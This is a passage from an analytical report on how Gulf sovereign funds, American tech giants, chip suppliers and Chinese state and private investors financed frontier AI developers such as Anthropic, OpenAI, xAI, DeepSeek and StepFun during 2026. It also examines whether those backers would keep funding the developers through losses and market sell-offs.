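MGX has promised returns to outside investors. The investors in its $49 billion fund include pension funds, other large institutions and regional sovereign funds, according to Dina. The fund beat its $45 billion target, so MGX persuaded many outsiders that it would make money. In October 2026 MGX's board discussed selling some holdings to pay these investors early, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026).

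Outside investors should make it harder for MGX to support a failing developer. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, spreading capital among several funders could prevent a weak project from getting a second payment. A pension fund that invests in MGX's fund gains nothing from a data centre in Abu Dhabi and would object to a rescue that lost money. But this protection is incomplete. MGX hasn't said how much of the $49 billion came from other Gulf states, and Mubadala could pay for a rescue with its own money.

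These investors have done well so far. MGX calculated its $20 billion gain on Anthropic at the close of the first day's trading, and the shares fell about 8.5% the next day. Since the stake was worth at least as much as the gain, MGX must have lost at least $1.7 billion that day.

A profit doesn't rule out a strategic motive. But ordinary investors would have been very happy with that return, which weakens the claim that Gulf money kept Anthropic going after they would have stopped investing.

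### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic originally refused money from the Gulf on national security and moral grounds but later reversed its position, according to Semafor. The reversal came before February 2026, since MGX already owned shares when it co-led that month's funding round.

Anthropic's reversal on MGX is the best hint that Gulf money mattered to one of the leading developers. The company probably wanted the capital more than it had before. Its objections had nothing to do with its share price, and MGX's chairman was still another country's national security adviser when Anthropic accepted the money. Semafor reports the reversal alongside Anthropic's computing costs, at least $1.25 billion a month by mid-2026, and an investor's remark about the danger of growing so fast that the company went bankrupt.

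Anthropic may have wanted Gulf money without needing it to survive. With more potential investors, it could ask for a higher price, sell a smaller stake or keep more cash for a bad year. Any of these might have been worth the embarrassment of changing its policy. The later rounds suggest that by 2026 it could have raised the money elsewhere, though perhaps on worse terms. This is less certain for when it first accepted Gulf investors, before its revenue had grown so much.

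### Staying after others leave

No Gulf fund is known to have supported a frontier developer that private investors had abandoned. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all still had private backers when Gulf funds invested, so these investments don't yet show what the funds would do in a crisis. Even xAI, which merged with SpaceX soon after its January round, now belongs to a company that raised $85.7 billion from public investors.

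OpenAI's disappointing funding round in the autumn of 2026 came closest to such a test. Emirati investors took part, but neither they nor anyone else made up the shortfall of at least $10 billion. OpenAI may have preferred to sell fewer shares at the reduced valuation, so the Emiratis did not necessarily refuse. Still, one would expect a rescuer with unlimited money to have covered the shortfall.

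MGX's budget would limit a rescue in any case. Its planned $10 billion a year is a fifth of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026. That could still make the difference if private investors were willing to provide nearly all the money for another year, but it couldn't replace their funding.

Gulf funds have taken large risks on money-losing companies before. In 2017, PIF and Mubadala put large sums into SoftBank's $93 billion Vision Fund, which backed the office-rental company WeWork. WeWork later filed for bankruptcy despite this backing. The case is weak evidence about AI, because SoftBank managed the fund and PIF and Mubadala didn't choose each investment.

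### War, oil and Saudi priorities

Gulf governments had good reason to cut their spending in 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which then struck neighbouring Arab states and forced the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. A fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait. Within two weeks, a Gulf official said three of the region's four largest economies were reviewing their investments and might go back on some pledges, according to Reuters' *UAE says no change to investment plans*.

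Gulf sovereign funds kept investing, committing $53.9 billion between January and June, their most active first half on record, according to Khaleej Times' *Global sovereign wealth funds invest $29.4 billion in 114 deals* (2026). In October, Global SWF projected that the wider region's state investors would spend $136 billion over the year. That would be well below 2025, when one very large takeover by PIF raised the total, but still the second-highest annual total on record. These figures cover all investments, so AI investment could still have fallen. However, MGX joined Anthropic's $65 billion round three months into the war and bought more shares in November.

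QIA was the one large fund to slow down in the spring. It invested about $2 billion less per quarter than its earlier average, according to The National's *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war* (2026), but by October it was on course to exceed its annual average for 2020–25. A week after Iranian drones hit Amazon facilities in the Gulf, its partner Brookfield confirmed that their $20 billion AI infrastructure plan would go ahead. QIA may still have to cut back. Qatar's budget deficit reached $5.8 billion by the end of June, which could lead the government to withdraw money from the fund for the first time.

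The war affected oil income unevenly. Aramco couldn't export freely, but it sold crude at an average of $108.1 a barrel in the second quarter, up from $66.7 a year earlier, according to Argus Media. Its adjusted profit rose by $8.2 billion to $33.4 billion. The Saudi government still raised its projected budget deficit from 3.3% to 4.9% of GDP, according to EnterpriseAM's *Moody’s sees Saudi Arabia reprioritizing toward projects that generate liquidity sooner* (2026).

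PIF had begun to revise its priorities before the war. Reuters' *Saudi Arabian sovereign wealth fund PIF set to announce strategy revamp* reported in February that the new strategy would favour AI, among other sectors, and scale back costly megaprojects such as The Line, a planned 170-kilometre-long desert city. PIF's governor later said the fund was delaying parts of Neom, the development that includes The Line, to make room for the 2030 World Expo, the 2034 football World Cup and AI, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi Wealth Fund Sets New Strategy to Build Global Champions*. In October, the rating agency Moody's still listed AI among PIF's priorities and expected the fund to spend 600–800 billion riyals in 2026–2030, compared with about 750 billion in the previous five years.

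These changes protect AI projects in Saudi Arabia more than stakes in American developers. The National's *Saudi Arabia's PIF targets 80 per cent domestic investment* (2026) reports that PIF plans to keep 20% of its portfolio abroad, down from a peak of 30%. Ten percentage points of its $925 billion portfolio is about $92 billion, more than Anthropic raised in its public offering. Only a small part of that would have gone to AI developers, but a foreign company hoping for a Saudi rescue now has to compete for less money.

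None of these pressures seems to have reduced the Gulf's AI commitments in 2026. This is weak evidence that the funds would protect AI spending whatever else they had to cut, because they kept buying many other assets too and may have had plenty of money left. A shortage that forced them to choose between supporting a developer and paying for public services would be a much harder test.

Anger at the United States over the war could also lead Gulf governments to pull their money out. Semafor's *War or peace, Gulf wealth funds keep investing* calls this unlikely, partly because no company outside the United States could absorb the tens of billions of dollars that Gulf investors might otherwise put into OpenAI and Anthropic. This lack of alternatives makes the money more dependable for American developers as a group, but the funds could still decline to support the weakest of them.

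### Models built in the Gulf

The UAE has a stake in OpenAI, a foreign developer, but Gulf organisations have also trained models at home, including Falcon and K2 in Abu Dhabi and Humain's ALLaM in Saudi Arabia. If one of these organisations were within a year of the leaders, the region's governments could be adding a competitor to the race rather than helping to finance the existing ones.

ALLaM does not appear to be close to the best general-purpose models. PIF and Aramco describe it as one of the most powerful Arabic models, which is a much narrower claim. Humain's agreement to deploy Grok in Saudi Arabia also suggests that ALLaM doesn't meet all of the country's needs.

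Falcon and K2 probably fall short as well. None of the five developers that Epoch AI placed at the frontier of compute in late 2025 came from the Gulf. This isn't conclusive, because a developer that imitates the leaders may stay within a year of them on far less compute. But it would need strong results to show this, and neither model is known for matching the leaders of the past year.

The new data centres could eventually help a local developer catch up, but for now the governments building them are courting foreign customers. OpenAI is a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, and xAI has an agreement with Humain. Humain has also reached a preliminary deal to supply up to 50 megawatts to the cloud company Nebius. To train a leading model, a local developer would need its government to reserve much of this capacity for it and give up the rental income.

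## Tech giants' cash flows

Tech giants put far more money into AI than the Gulf funds do. They train their own frontier models, buy stakes in other developers, and build data centres to rent out. Training models and buying stakes can directly keep a developer at the frontier, but renting out a data centre usually can't, because the developer still has to pay the rent. However, a tech giant that charges too little rent or waits years for payment is in effect subsidising the developer.

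The same chips can be used to train a model one month and to select advertisements or serve cloud customers the next, and company accounts seldom separate these uses. We therefore can't infer from a capital budget of $200 billion how much a company would pay to keep its own AI developer competitive.

### Meta

Meta trains its own models and still earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Its capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and the company plans to spend $135–145 billion in 2026.

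This spending now exceeds the cash coming in. For the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported $32.79 billion of cash from operations and $34.91 billion of capital spending, leaving free cash flow of minus $2.12 billion. Companies define free cash flow as operating cash minus capital spending, which is simpler than Jensen's measure because it ignores the projects' expected returns.

Meta could cover such a shortfall for nearly ten years with the $82.45 billion in cash and securities it held at the end of September. If a recession cut its operating cash flow by a third and it kept spending as before, that money would last about a year and a half. Meta can also borrow, as it did in October 2025 when it sold $30 billion of bonds. But it has already promised much of its future income. Singh's *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?* puts its future spending commitments at $825 billion.

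No outside investor sets a price for Meta's AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, so the price test gives no result. Meta's own share price is a poor substitute because it also reflects advertising and lawsuits. The shares rose almost 6% in the hours after the October results but had fallen about 12% by the end of the month, according to Mint's *Why did investors dump technology stocks this week?*

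Meta shareholders who dislike the spending can sell their shares, but they can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes. A new class of non-voting shares, which takes effect in January 2027, will further protect his position. Meta plans to give every shareholder one new share for each share they own, at a later date it has not yet set. If Zuckerberg sold all his new shares, he would halve his financial stake and keep the same control, so a loss on AI would cost him half as much. He has signed an agreement with Meta covering such sales, which may prevent him from selling them all. Meta will also be able to issue non-voting shares to raise money for AI without weakening his control.

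Zuckerberg has already kept spending on AI after a failure. Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, disappointed many of the developers who tried it. Within three months Meta had agreed to invest about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under him. In October 2026 Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder Meta's "first frontier model", which suggests he had paid for well over a year of work before Meta had a model he considered to be at the frontier.

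An independent developer with the same record would have had to persuade investors to fund a fresh start. Meta doesn't quite pass the persistence test, though, because its laboratory had never had separate funding from return-bound investors who could leave. The refinancing trap is also a poor explanation, because Meta began a new line of models under new management rather than just finishing the Llama models. Zuckerberg may simply have expected the new models to be profitable.

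Meta's gains from its own frontier model are less obvious than its gains from AI in general. It credits AI with substantial extra advertising revenue, through better recommendations and more time spent on its apps. But that revenue comes from its core business, and Meta expects the laboratory's work to take longer to earn a return. One definite benefit of having its own model is that Meta could buy less from competitors. It is one of Anthropic's largest customers and has been looking to reduce its use of Claude, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). But buying from several rival developers would give Meta much of the same protection for far less money.

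Meta's virtual-reality business suggests that Zuckerberg will tolerate losses for a long time. Meta expects the division, Reality Labs, to lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and around $15 billion in 2027. Meta says the planned reduction comes from moving investment to other priorities, mainly AI, so Zuckerberg is apparently cutting back because he prefers another project, not because the losses are too large.

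Meta could also give up on frontier models without wasting its data centres. It describes its capacity as flexible enough to move between training models, running the core business and supporting new products. In the exit condition, this flexibility raises what Meta would recover by stopping, so it has more reason to quit than a developer that would have to sell its chips in a slump. Meta might therefore keep building data centres even after it stopped training frontier models.

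### xAI and SpaceX

xAI depended on new funding before SpaceX bought it. SpaceX's accounts now combine xAI with the social network X in a single AI segment. That segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and capital spending of $12.7 billion, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor who analysed SpaceX's listing documents. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026) puts the segment's losses at $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

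SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares in February 2026, so the purchase used no cash, but SpaceX also took on xAI's bills. AI capital spending was $7.7 billion in the first quarter and $15.8 billion in the second, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The total of $23.5 billion exceeds the $20 billion that xAI had raised in January. On its own, xAI would have had to find more money by the summer or build more slowly.

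Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* (2026) describes Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet business, as "effectively subsidizing" xAI. But Starlink's operating income of $4.4 billion in 2025 was only about a third of that year's AI capital spending, and its $1.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 was only about a tenth of that quarter's. SpaceX had $29.1 billion of debt in March and raised $85.7 billion by selling shares to the public on 12 June. Unlike Meta, which has a large profit to spend, SpaceX seems to have raised money for AI partly on its reputation.

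Revenue at SpaceX's AI segment then rose from $818 million in the first quarter (Axios, *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, 2026) to $7.6 billion in the third. The segment made a profit of $431 million in the third quarter, compared with a loss of $1.7 billion a year earlier (The Free Press Journal, *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion*, 2026).

Most of this money came from renting out computing power, mainly to other developers, as KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reports. Anthropic alone pays $15 billion a year under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Grok, xAI's own model, has trailed its rivals. The segment's profit was small relative to its rental income, so Grok and X may well still be losing money.

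SpaceX's merger with xAI looks more like a rescue of Grok than of the data centres, though the evidence is incomplete. The data centres have turned out to be a viable business, and SpaceX's money let them grow faster. Investors hadn't abandoned xAI, since they had put in $20 billion only weeks before the merger. They might have refused the next, larger round, but the merger came before that was tested.

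The merger price doesn't show what outside investors thought Grok was worth, because Elon Musk ran both companies. Outside investors did put a price on SpaceX in its public offering, but that price covered rockets, satellites, data centres and Grok together. SpaceX attributed 93% of its potential market to AI, but an investor could have believed this and still expected most of the profit to come from renting out computers.

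Running data centres also fits SpaceX's stated purpose better than running a chatbot. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), its listing prospectus, argues that its rockets and satellite factories could help it put large amounts of AI computing into orbit. That plan needs customers for computing power, but Grok needn't be one of them. SpaceX can't rent Anthropic the chips that Grok uses. If demand for computing stays high, SpaceX has a growing financial reason to stop training its own models, even though it has plenty of money to continue.

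SpaceX has shown no sign of reaching a limit on its spending. KSL reports that the company expected capital spending to stay near the third-quarter level of $19.6 billion, while The Free Press Journal gives a fourth-quarter forecast of $35–40 billion. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that analysts expect the company's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. On that path, SpaceX would depend heavily on lenders, who have no strategic stake in Grok's competition with Claude.

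### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Epoch AI counted only one of the three big cloud companies, Google, among the developers at the frontier of compute in late 2025. Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, MAI and Nova, but have influenced the frontier more by funding OpenAI and Anthropic. If Amazon stopped training Nova, its customers could still use Claude on its cloud.

The table shows how far each company's cash covered its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, using figures from Meta and Singh.

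| Company | Own models | Holds a stake in | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Gemini | Anthropic | Negative for a second quarter |
| Amazon | Nova | Anthropic, OpenAI | Nearly –$35 billion |
| Meta | Muse | – | –$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | MAI | OpenAI, Anthropic | +$18.6 billion |

A cloud company may not need a strategic reason to build data centres if renting them out earns enough. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If 65% of the building cost goes on equipment that lasts six years and the rest on structures that last 20, replacing them costs about $4.8 billion a year. If investors also want a 10% annual return on their $38 billion, the owner needs roughly $9.5 billion a year in rent. That rises to about $11.5 billion if the equipment is obsolete after four years.

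Customers seemed willing to pay in 2026. Thoelcke's *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026) reports that companies renting out chips had customers lined up for years. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) describes a survey in which none of 180 senior technology executives at large American companies planned to cut their AI budgets. The survey ended in July, before share prices fell in the autumn.

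AI sales are still small compared with the spending. Amazon's chief executive said in July that its AI business was bringing in more than $25 billion a year, according to finanzen.at's *Not Alphabet. Not Meta. This Is the Magnificent Seven Stock I’d Buy* (2026), while Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because what Amazon builds this year will bring in revenue for years and some of the money goes to warehouses. Even so, the spending only makes sense if AI sales grow several times over.

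Cloud income might therefore justify the data centres, but it can't by itself justify training a frontier model, because Google could earn cloud income without Gemini by renting its chips to Anthropic. Google's stronger reason to train Gemini is to protect its search revenue. If people start asking chatbots the questions they used to type into Google, the company loses advertising revenue unless the chatbot is its own. Alphabet's search revenue was weaker than investors expected in the third quarter, which makes this threat more credible and leaves the company with less money to respond.

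The rent that cloud companies collect from AI developers depends partly on the developers' funding. If a developer as large as Anthropic failed, its cloud suppliers would lose a customer and might have to rent the same machines to someone else for less. They therefore have a reason to help keep their customers in business, especially those that would be hard to replace.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

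In *circular financing*, a supplier invests in a developer that then buys the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in a developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If the chips cost $4 billion to produce, the chipmaker has spent a net $4 billion on the shares. It profits if they are worth more than that, whereas a pension fund that paid $10 billion for the same shares would profit only if they were worth more than $10 billion.

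This advantage exists only if the investment leads to extra sales. If the developer would have bought the chips anyway, or the chipmaker could have sold them to someone else, the shares cost the chipmaker the full $10 billion. Suppliers probably gained little from this while computing power was sold out. They would gain much more in a slump, because chips that a failing developer didn't buy might go unsold. Suppliers that still had the cash might then want to support a developer just as investors who need a financial return were leaving.

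Anthropic's listing in November 2026 shows how such investment complicates the price test. Alongside the public offering, the company privately sold $26 billion of shares at the offering price of $83 a share to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All seven supply chips, memory or cloud computing, so they gain when developers buy more computing power.

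The suppliers paid the same share price as public investors, so on the price test alone they look like return-bound investors. But Anthropic could have rewarded them by buying more from them or accepting higher prices for what it bought. There is no public evidence that it did, but such a reward wouldn't show up in the share price. The public price may also have depended on the suppliers' investment. They provided $26 billion of the $107.3 billion total (24%), and investors may pay more for a company that has just received that much cash from its suppliers.

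Demand for Anthropic's public offering was strong enough that it could probably have raised the money without a private sale to its suppliers. Its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million, on revenue of $16.96 billion, so the sale doesn't look like a rescue. The suppliers' money gives it more room to pay its enormous computing bills.

Circular financing can also spread trouble from one company to another. Anthropic warned investors that its computing suppliers rely on outside finance and credit support. If such funding became scarce, suppliers might deliver capacity late, charge more for it or fail to provide it. A developer could then fall behind because its supplier's lenders had lost confidence, even if its own investors were still willing to fund it.

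Such deals may not increase the number of developers. CNAS warns that circular financing and mergers between different parts of the AI industry may make the industry more concentrated. A supplier gains most from a developer that will place large orders for years, so it has more reason to invest in Anthropic than in a struggling competitor.

### The autumn sell-off

Technology shares peaked in early October 2026 and then fell as investors began to doubt that AI spending would pay off. Alphabet's shares fell 13% in one day at the end of the month, after it reported weak search revenue and more negative free cash flow. Amazon's fell 5.6% over two days. The Federal Reserve's first interest rate increase since 2023 made matters worse, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026).

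The next fall came as investors began to worry that companies would be unable to build data centres, as well as that they might build too many. The S&P 500 dropped 4.4% two days after American voters backed limits on data centres in the November midterm elections, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites a UBS estimate that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028.

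During trading that day, Nvidia fell 9% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power and relies heavily on debt, fell 12%. Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2.5% and 2%. Investors seemed to distinguish between companies that could pay for their own data centres and those that needed lenders, though the tech giants also had other businesses to cushion the loss.

By late November the tech giants had lost much of this protection. On the 25th, Alphabet traded about 35% below its midyear level, and the Nasdaq-100 index of large, mostly technology companies was briefly 20% below its October record. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85, 11% below the $83 the suppliers had paid a week earlier. SoftBank fell 14% in Tokyo. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) links that drop to fears that OpenAI would find it harder to raise money.

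Concern over debt probably mattered more than the share prices themselves, because a company that has spent its own cash has to borrow to keep building. PYMNTS calculates that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Only Microsoft covered its spending with cash from operations. Moody's estimated that the five companies had about $770 billion of debt at midyear and another $2.8 trillion of spending commitments, according to Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* (2026).

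The cost of insuring a company's debt against default shows how worried lenders are. At the rates Singh reports, insuring $10 million of debt for a year cost about $84,000 for Alphabet and $266,500 for SpaceX at the end of October. Both costs reached new records in November. CoreWeave was in a much worse position, with investors demanding a yield of almost 18% on its bonds. Alphabet could still borrow cheaply enough for new data centres to be worth considering, but few data centres would earn enough to cover a rate like CoreWeave's.

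### Did anyone cut back?

No tech giant is known to have cut its plans by the end of November because of the sell-off. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled in late October that they would keep spending (Kitson, 2026, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*). Microsoft lowered its annual forecast by $5 billion, but it blamed delays at the smaller cloud companies that supply it with capacity (ServerNews, 2026, *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД*). Meta had raised the bottom of its range a week before the worst of the October losses and expected to continue "investing aggressively" in 2027.

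Companies without a frontier model of their own behaved much like the tech giants, so the giants' behaviour does not show that they have no limit. The cloud company Nebius raised its 2026 spending plan to about $27 billion on 12 November, and its shares fell nearly 12% before the market opened. It expected customer prepayments and loans secured on its contracts to cover 75–85% of its 2027 spending, according to CNA's *Nebius pares back 2026 revenue forecast on capacity delays, shares slump* (2026). Nebius has no search engine to protect and no founder's chatbot to fund from other profits, so strong demand is enough to explain why it kept building. Demand could also explain much of what Amazon and Microsoft did.

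Long contracts also make the spending hard to stop. Alphabet has more than $1 trillion of future commitments and Meta has $825 billion, so some of their spending would continue even if their managers had changed their minds. The companies set out their plans in October, before the heaviest losses, so investors had little time to persuade managers to change course. Meta was still preparing its 2027 budget.

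The autumn was therefore a weak version of the limit test, since it showed only that tech giants will keep spending through a few bad weeks while customers are still waiting for computing power. A better test would be a year in which rents for computing power fell and a company's own models kept losing money. Even then, total capital spending could be a misleading measure of investment in frontier models. Meta, for example, could halve its data-centre budget and still train a leading model, or keep the budget and use every new chip for advertising.

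In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud builders to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending. Moody's nevertheless forecast that the five tech giants and CoreWeave would together spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, up from about $800 billion in 2026.

Moody's also warned that a loss of confidence in AI would raise borrowing costs most for smaller cloud companies and for developers that depend on outside finance. Google and Meta could then gain an advantage over independent rivals without spending more on their own models, because those rivals would have to pay more for the same computing power or use less of it.

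## State funds and technology companies in China

China's central government and cities have announced enormous funds for AI, but private companies and investors have paid for most of the strongest Chinese models. Much of the public money goes to chipmakers and to small firms that don't train general-purpose models at all. Some of it does reach leading developers, and one of them, StepFun in Shanghai, may depend on it. (A billion yuan was worth about $150 million in late 2026.)

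### Announced sums and money paid

The largest fund is for chips. Fortune (2024) reports that the national semiconductor fund, or Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan for its third phase in 2024, almost as much as in its first two phases combined. The Ministry of Finance holds the biggest stake. In January 2025, the third phase and a Shanghai state-owned manager set up a national AI fund with registered capital of 60.06 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm*. Nearly all of that capital comes from the 344 billion yuan, so adding the two funds would count it twice.

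Registered capital is the money a fund's owners have committed to provide, which may arrive over several years. Zhang (2025) wrote that the chip fund had injected the full 60 billion yuan, but money held by a fund may not yet have reached developers. The AI fund's two investments in DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, total 2 billion yuan, about 3% of the fund's capital.

Headline figures can also include money from other investors. A *guidance fund* is a government fund that invests through other funds to attract private capital. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) reports that the city planned to put 4.71 billion yuan into one set of such investments and expected the funds to total 22.89 billion, making its own share about a fifth.

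The table compares announced sizes with what is known about spending. The regional figures come from China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025), and those for Shanghai's two funds come from The Standard's *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall* (2026).

| Fund | Announced size, yuan | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
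| Big Fund, third phase (2024) | 344 billion | 60 billion assigned to the national AI fund |
| National AI fund (2025) | 60 billion | 2 billion invested in DeepSeek |
| Three regional funds of the national venture capital guidance fund (2025) | Over 50 billion each | Registered by December 2025 |
| Shanghai AI fund (2024) | 22.5 billion | – |
| Shanghai Future Industries Fund | About 15 billion | 5.3 billion approved by April 2026 |

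SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford brief on research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, estimates that government venture funds invested $912 billion over a decade, with 23% going to 1.4 million AI-related firms. That is an average of about $150,000 per firm. The amounts varied widely, but with the money spread across so many firms, the few that train leading models may have received only a small share of the total.

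Cities also subsidise computing, often with vouchers that cover part of a firm's bill. Shanghai promised 600 million yuan of these vouchers in July 2025, less than a fifth of what Zhipu, a Beijing developer, alone spent on research that year. Vouchers can help a start-up train a small model, but they aren't enough to keep a company at the frontier.

### Who pays for the leading developers

DeepSeek first took state money in June 2026. Until then it relied on its parent, a hedge fund, according to The Information. It released V3, R1 and V4, the models it is best known for, before it had any outside shareholders.

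DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The national AI fund provided 1 billion, or 2%. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that the fund had at some point planned to lead the round.

The second round, in October, raised another 105.5 billion yuan, 27% of it from state investors, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The national AI fund again put in only 1 billion. Most of the other state money came from state-controlled companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the broker Citic Securities. Over both rounds, technology companies supplied about 42% of the money and state investors about 19%.

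DeepSeek probably didn't need the state investors, because without them it would still have raised 77 billion yuan, well above its original target of 50 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) attributes the larger round to overwhelming demand. Some of the state-controlled investors may have wanted the same things as private ones. An insurer needs returns to pay its policyholders, and a telecoms company may want a supplier of models for its cloud. But private companies in China may invest partly to please officials, so the percentages make the line between state and private money look clearer than it is.

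Moonshot, a Beijing developer, has had even less trouble attracting investors. In July it released Kimi K3, which approached the performance of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that the company then raised $3.5 billion after seeking $1–2 billion. (The title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars; it was US$35 billion.) By August Moonshot could turn away smaller institutions that wanted to become shareholders. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* lists its backers as the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent and the venture firm 5Y Capital. The article also reports that its annualised sales rose from $300 million in June to $1 billion in October.

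Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had more help from the state early on. State, industrial and venture investors put more than 8.3 billion yuan into it over eight rounds, and Beijing's state-owned capital bought shares again when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. CGTN (2026) reports that the public also placed orders for 1,159 times the number of shares on offer to them. By June the share price had risen about eighteenfold, valuing the company at $119 billion, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026).

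Investors paid that price for Zhipu even though it lost 4.72 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million in 2025, according to South China Morning Post (2026). Research and development alone cost 3.18 billion. Zhipu can't fund its models from sales, but it doesn't have to ask Beijing to cover the shortfall while shareholders are this keen.

MiniMax, based in Shanghai, is mostly a private venture. Its largest shareholders before it listed were Alibaba with 13.7%, the games company miHoYo with 6.4%, the venture firm IDG, and Tencent with 2.6%, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records revenue of $79 million and a pre-tax loss of $1.87 billion. Most of that loss arose because some investors' shares count as debts, which grow on paper when the company's value rises, although no cash leaves the company. China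 Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) puts the loss without this effect at 1.92 billion yuan, less than a sixth of the reported loss but still more than three times revenue.

StepFun, also in Shanghai, is the clearest case of a state-backed developer. The city's and its districts' investment companies own shares in it, and two people told Reuters that it is "heavily backed by state capital", according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026). Its revenue was nearly 500 million yuan in 2025. 凤凰网's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) reports that it raised more than 20 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Investors in the larger round, of almost $2.5 billion, included phone and component manufacturers and the Hong Kong government's investment company.

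| Developer | City | Sales | Largest recent funding | State money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | – | 105.5 billion yuan, October 2026 | About 19% of outside rounds |
| Moonshot | Beijing | $1 billion a year, October 2026 | $3.5 billion, July 2026 | None among its best-known backers |
| Zhipu | Beijing | 724 million yuan, 2025 | HK$4.3 billion listing, January 2026 | Several early rounds and the listing |
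| MiniMax | Shanghai | 539 million yuan, 2025 | – | None among its largest shareholders |
| StepFun | Shanghai | Nearly 500 million yuan, 2025 | Almost $2.5 billion, May 2026 | City, district and Hong Kong investors |

China's technology companies also train their own models. Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud company, makes Qwen. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Doubao, and Xiaomi funds its MiMo models from its phone and car sales. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the capital of the national AI fund. ByteDance reportedly planned about 160 billion yuan of capital spending for 2026 alone. As with the American tech giants, these budgets cover far more than frontier models, but even a tenth of them would exceed what the national AI fund is known to have given DeepSeek.

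Tencent has spread its money the most widely. It trains its own Hunyuan models and has invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun. Its 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek is ten times what the national AI fund put in. Tencent may want customers for its cloud and good models for its messaging app, WeChat, so its investments are strategic too.

The government also influences private funding by deciding who may invest. By April 2026 regulators had told several private technology firms to refuse American money unless officials approved it first, according to a Bloomberg report summarised on 鉅亨網's *#階躍星辰 新聞*. In June the Shanghai stock exchange clarified how AI developers without much revenue could list (Shen, 2026, *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*). The listing rule helps developers raise money without any public spending, but savers bear the risk. Because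 of the restriction on American investment, some state money may only replace private money that the government has kept out.

### A national fund and a city investor

The national AI fund got better terms from DeepSeek than private investors did. Private investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026) reports that the national fund kept its voting rights and could sell at any time. Unless it paid more for these rights, which seems unlikely, it passes the price test as well as any pension fund would. But an owner that mainly wants influence would also insist on voting rights.

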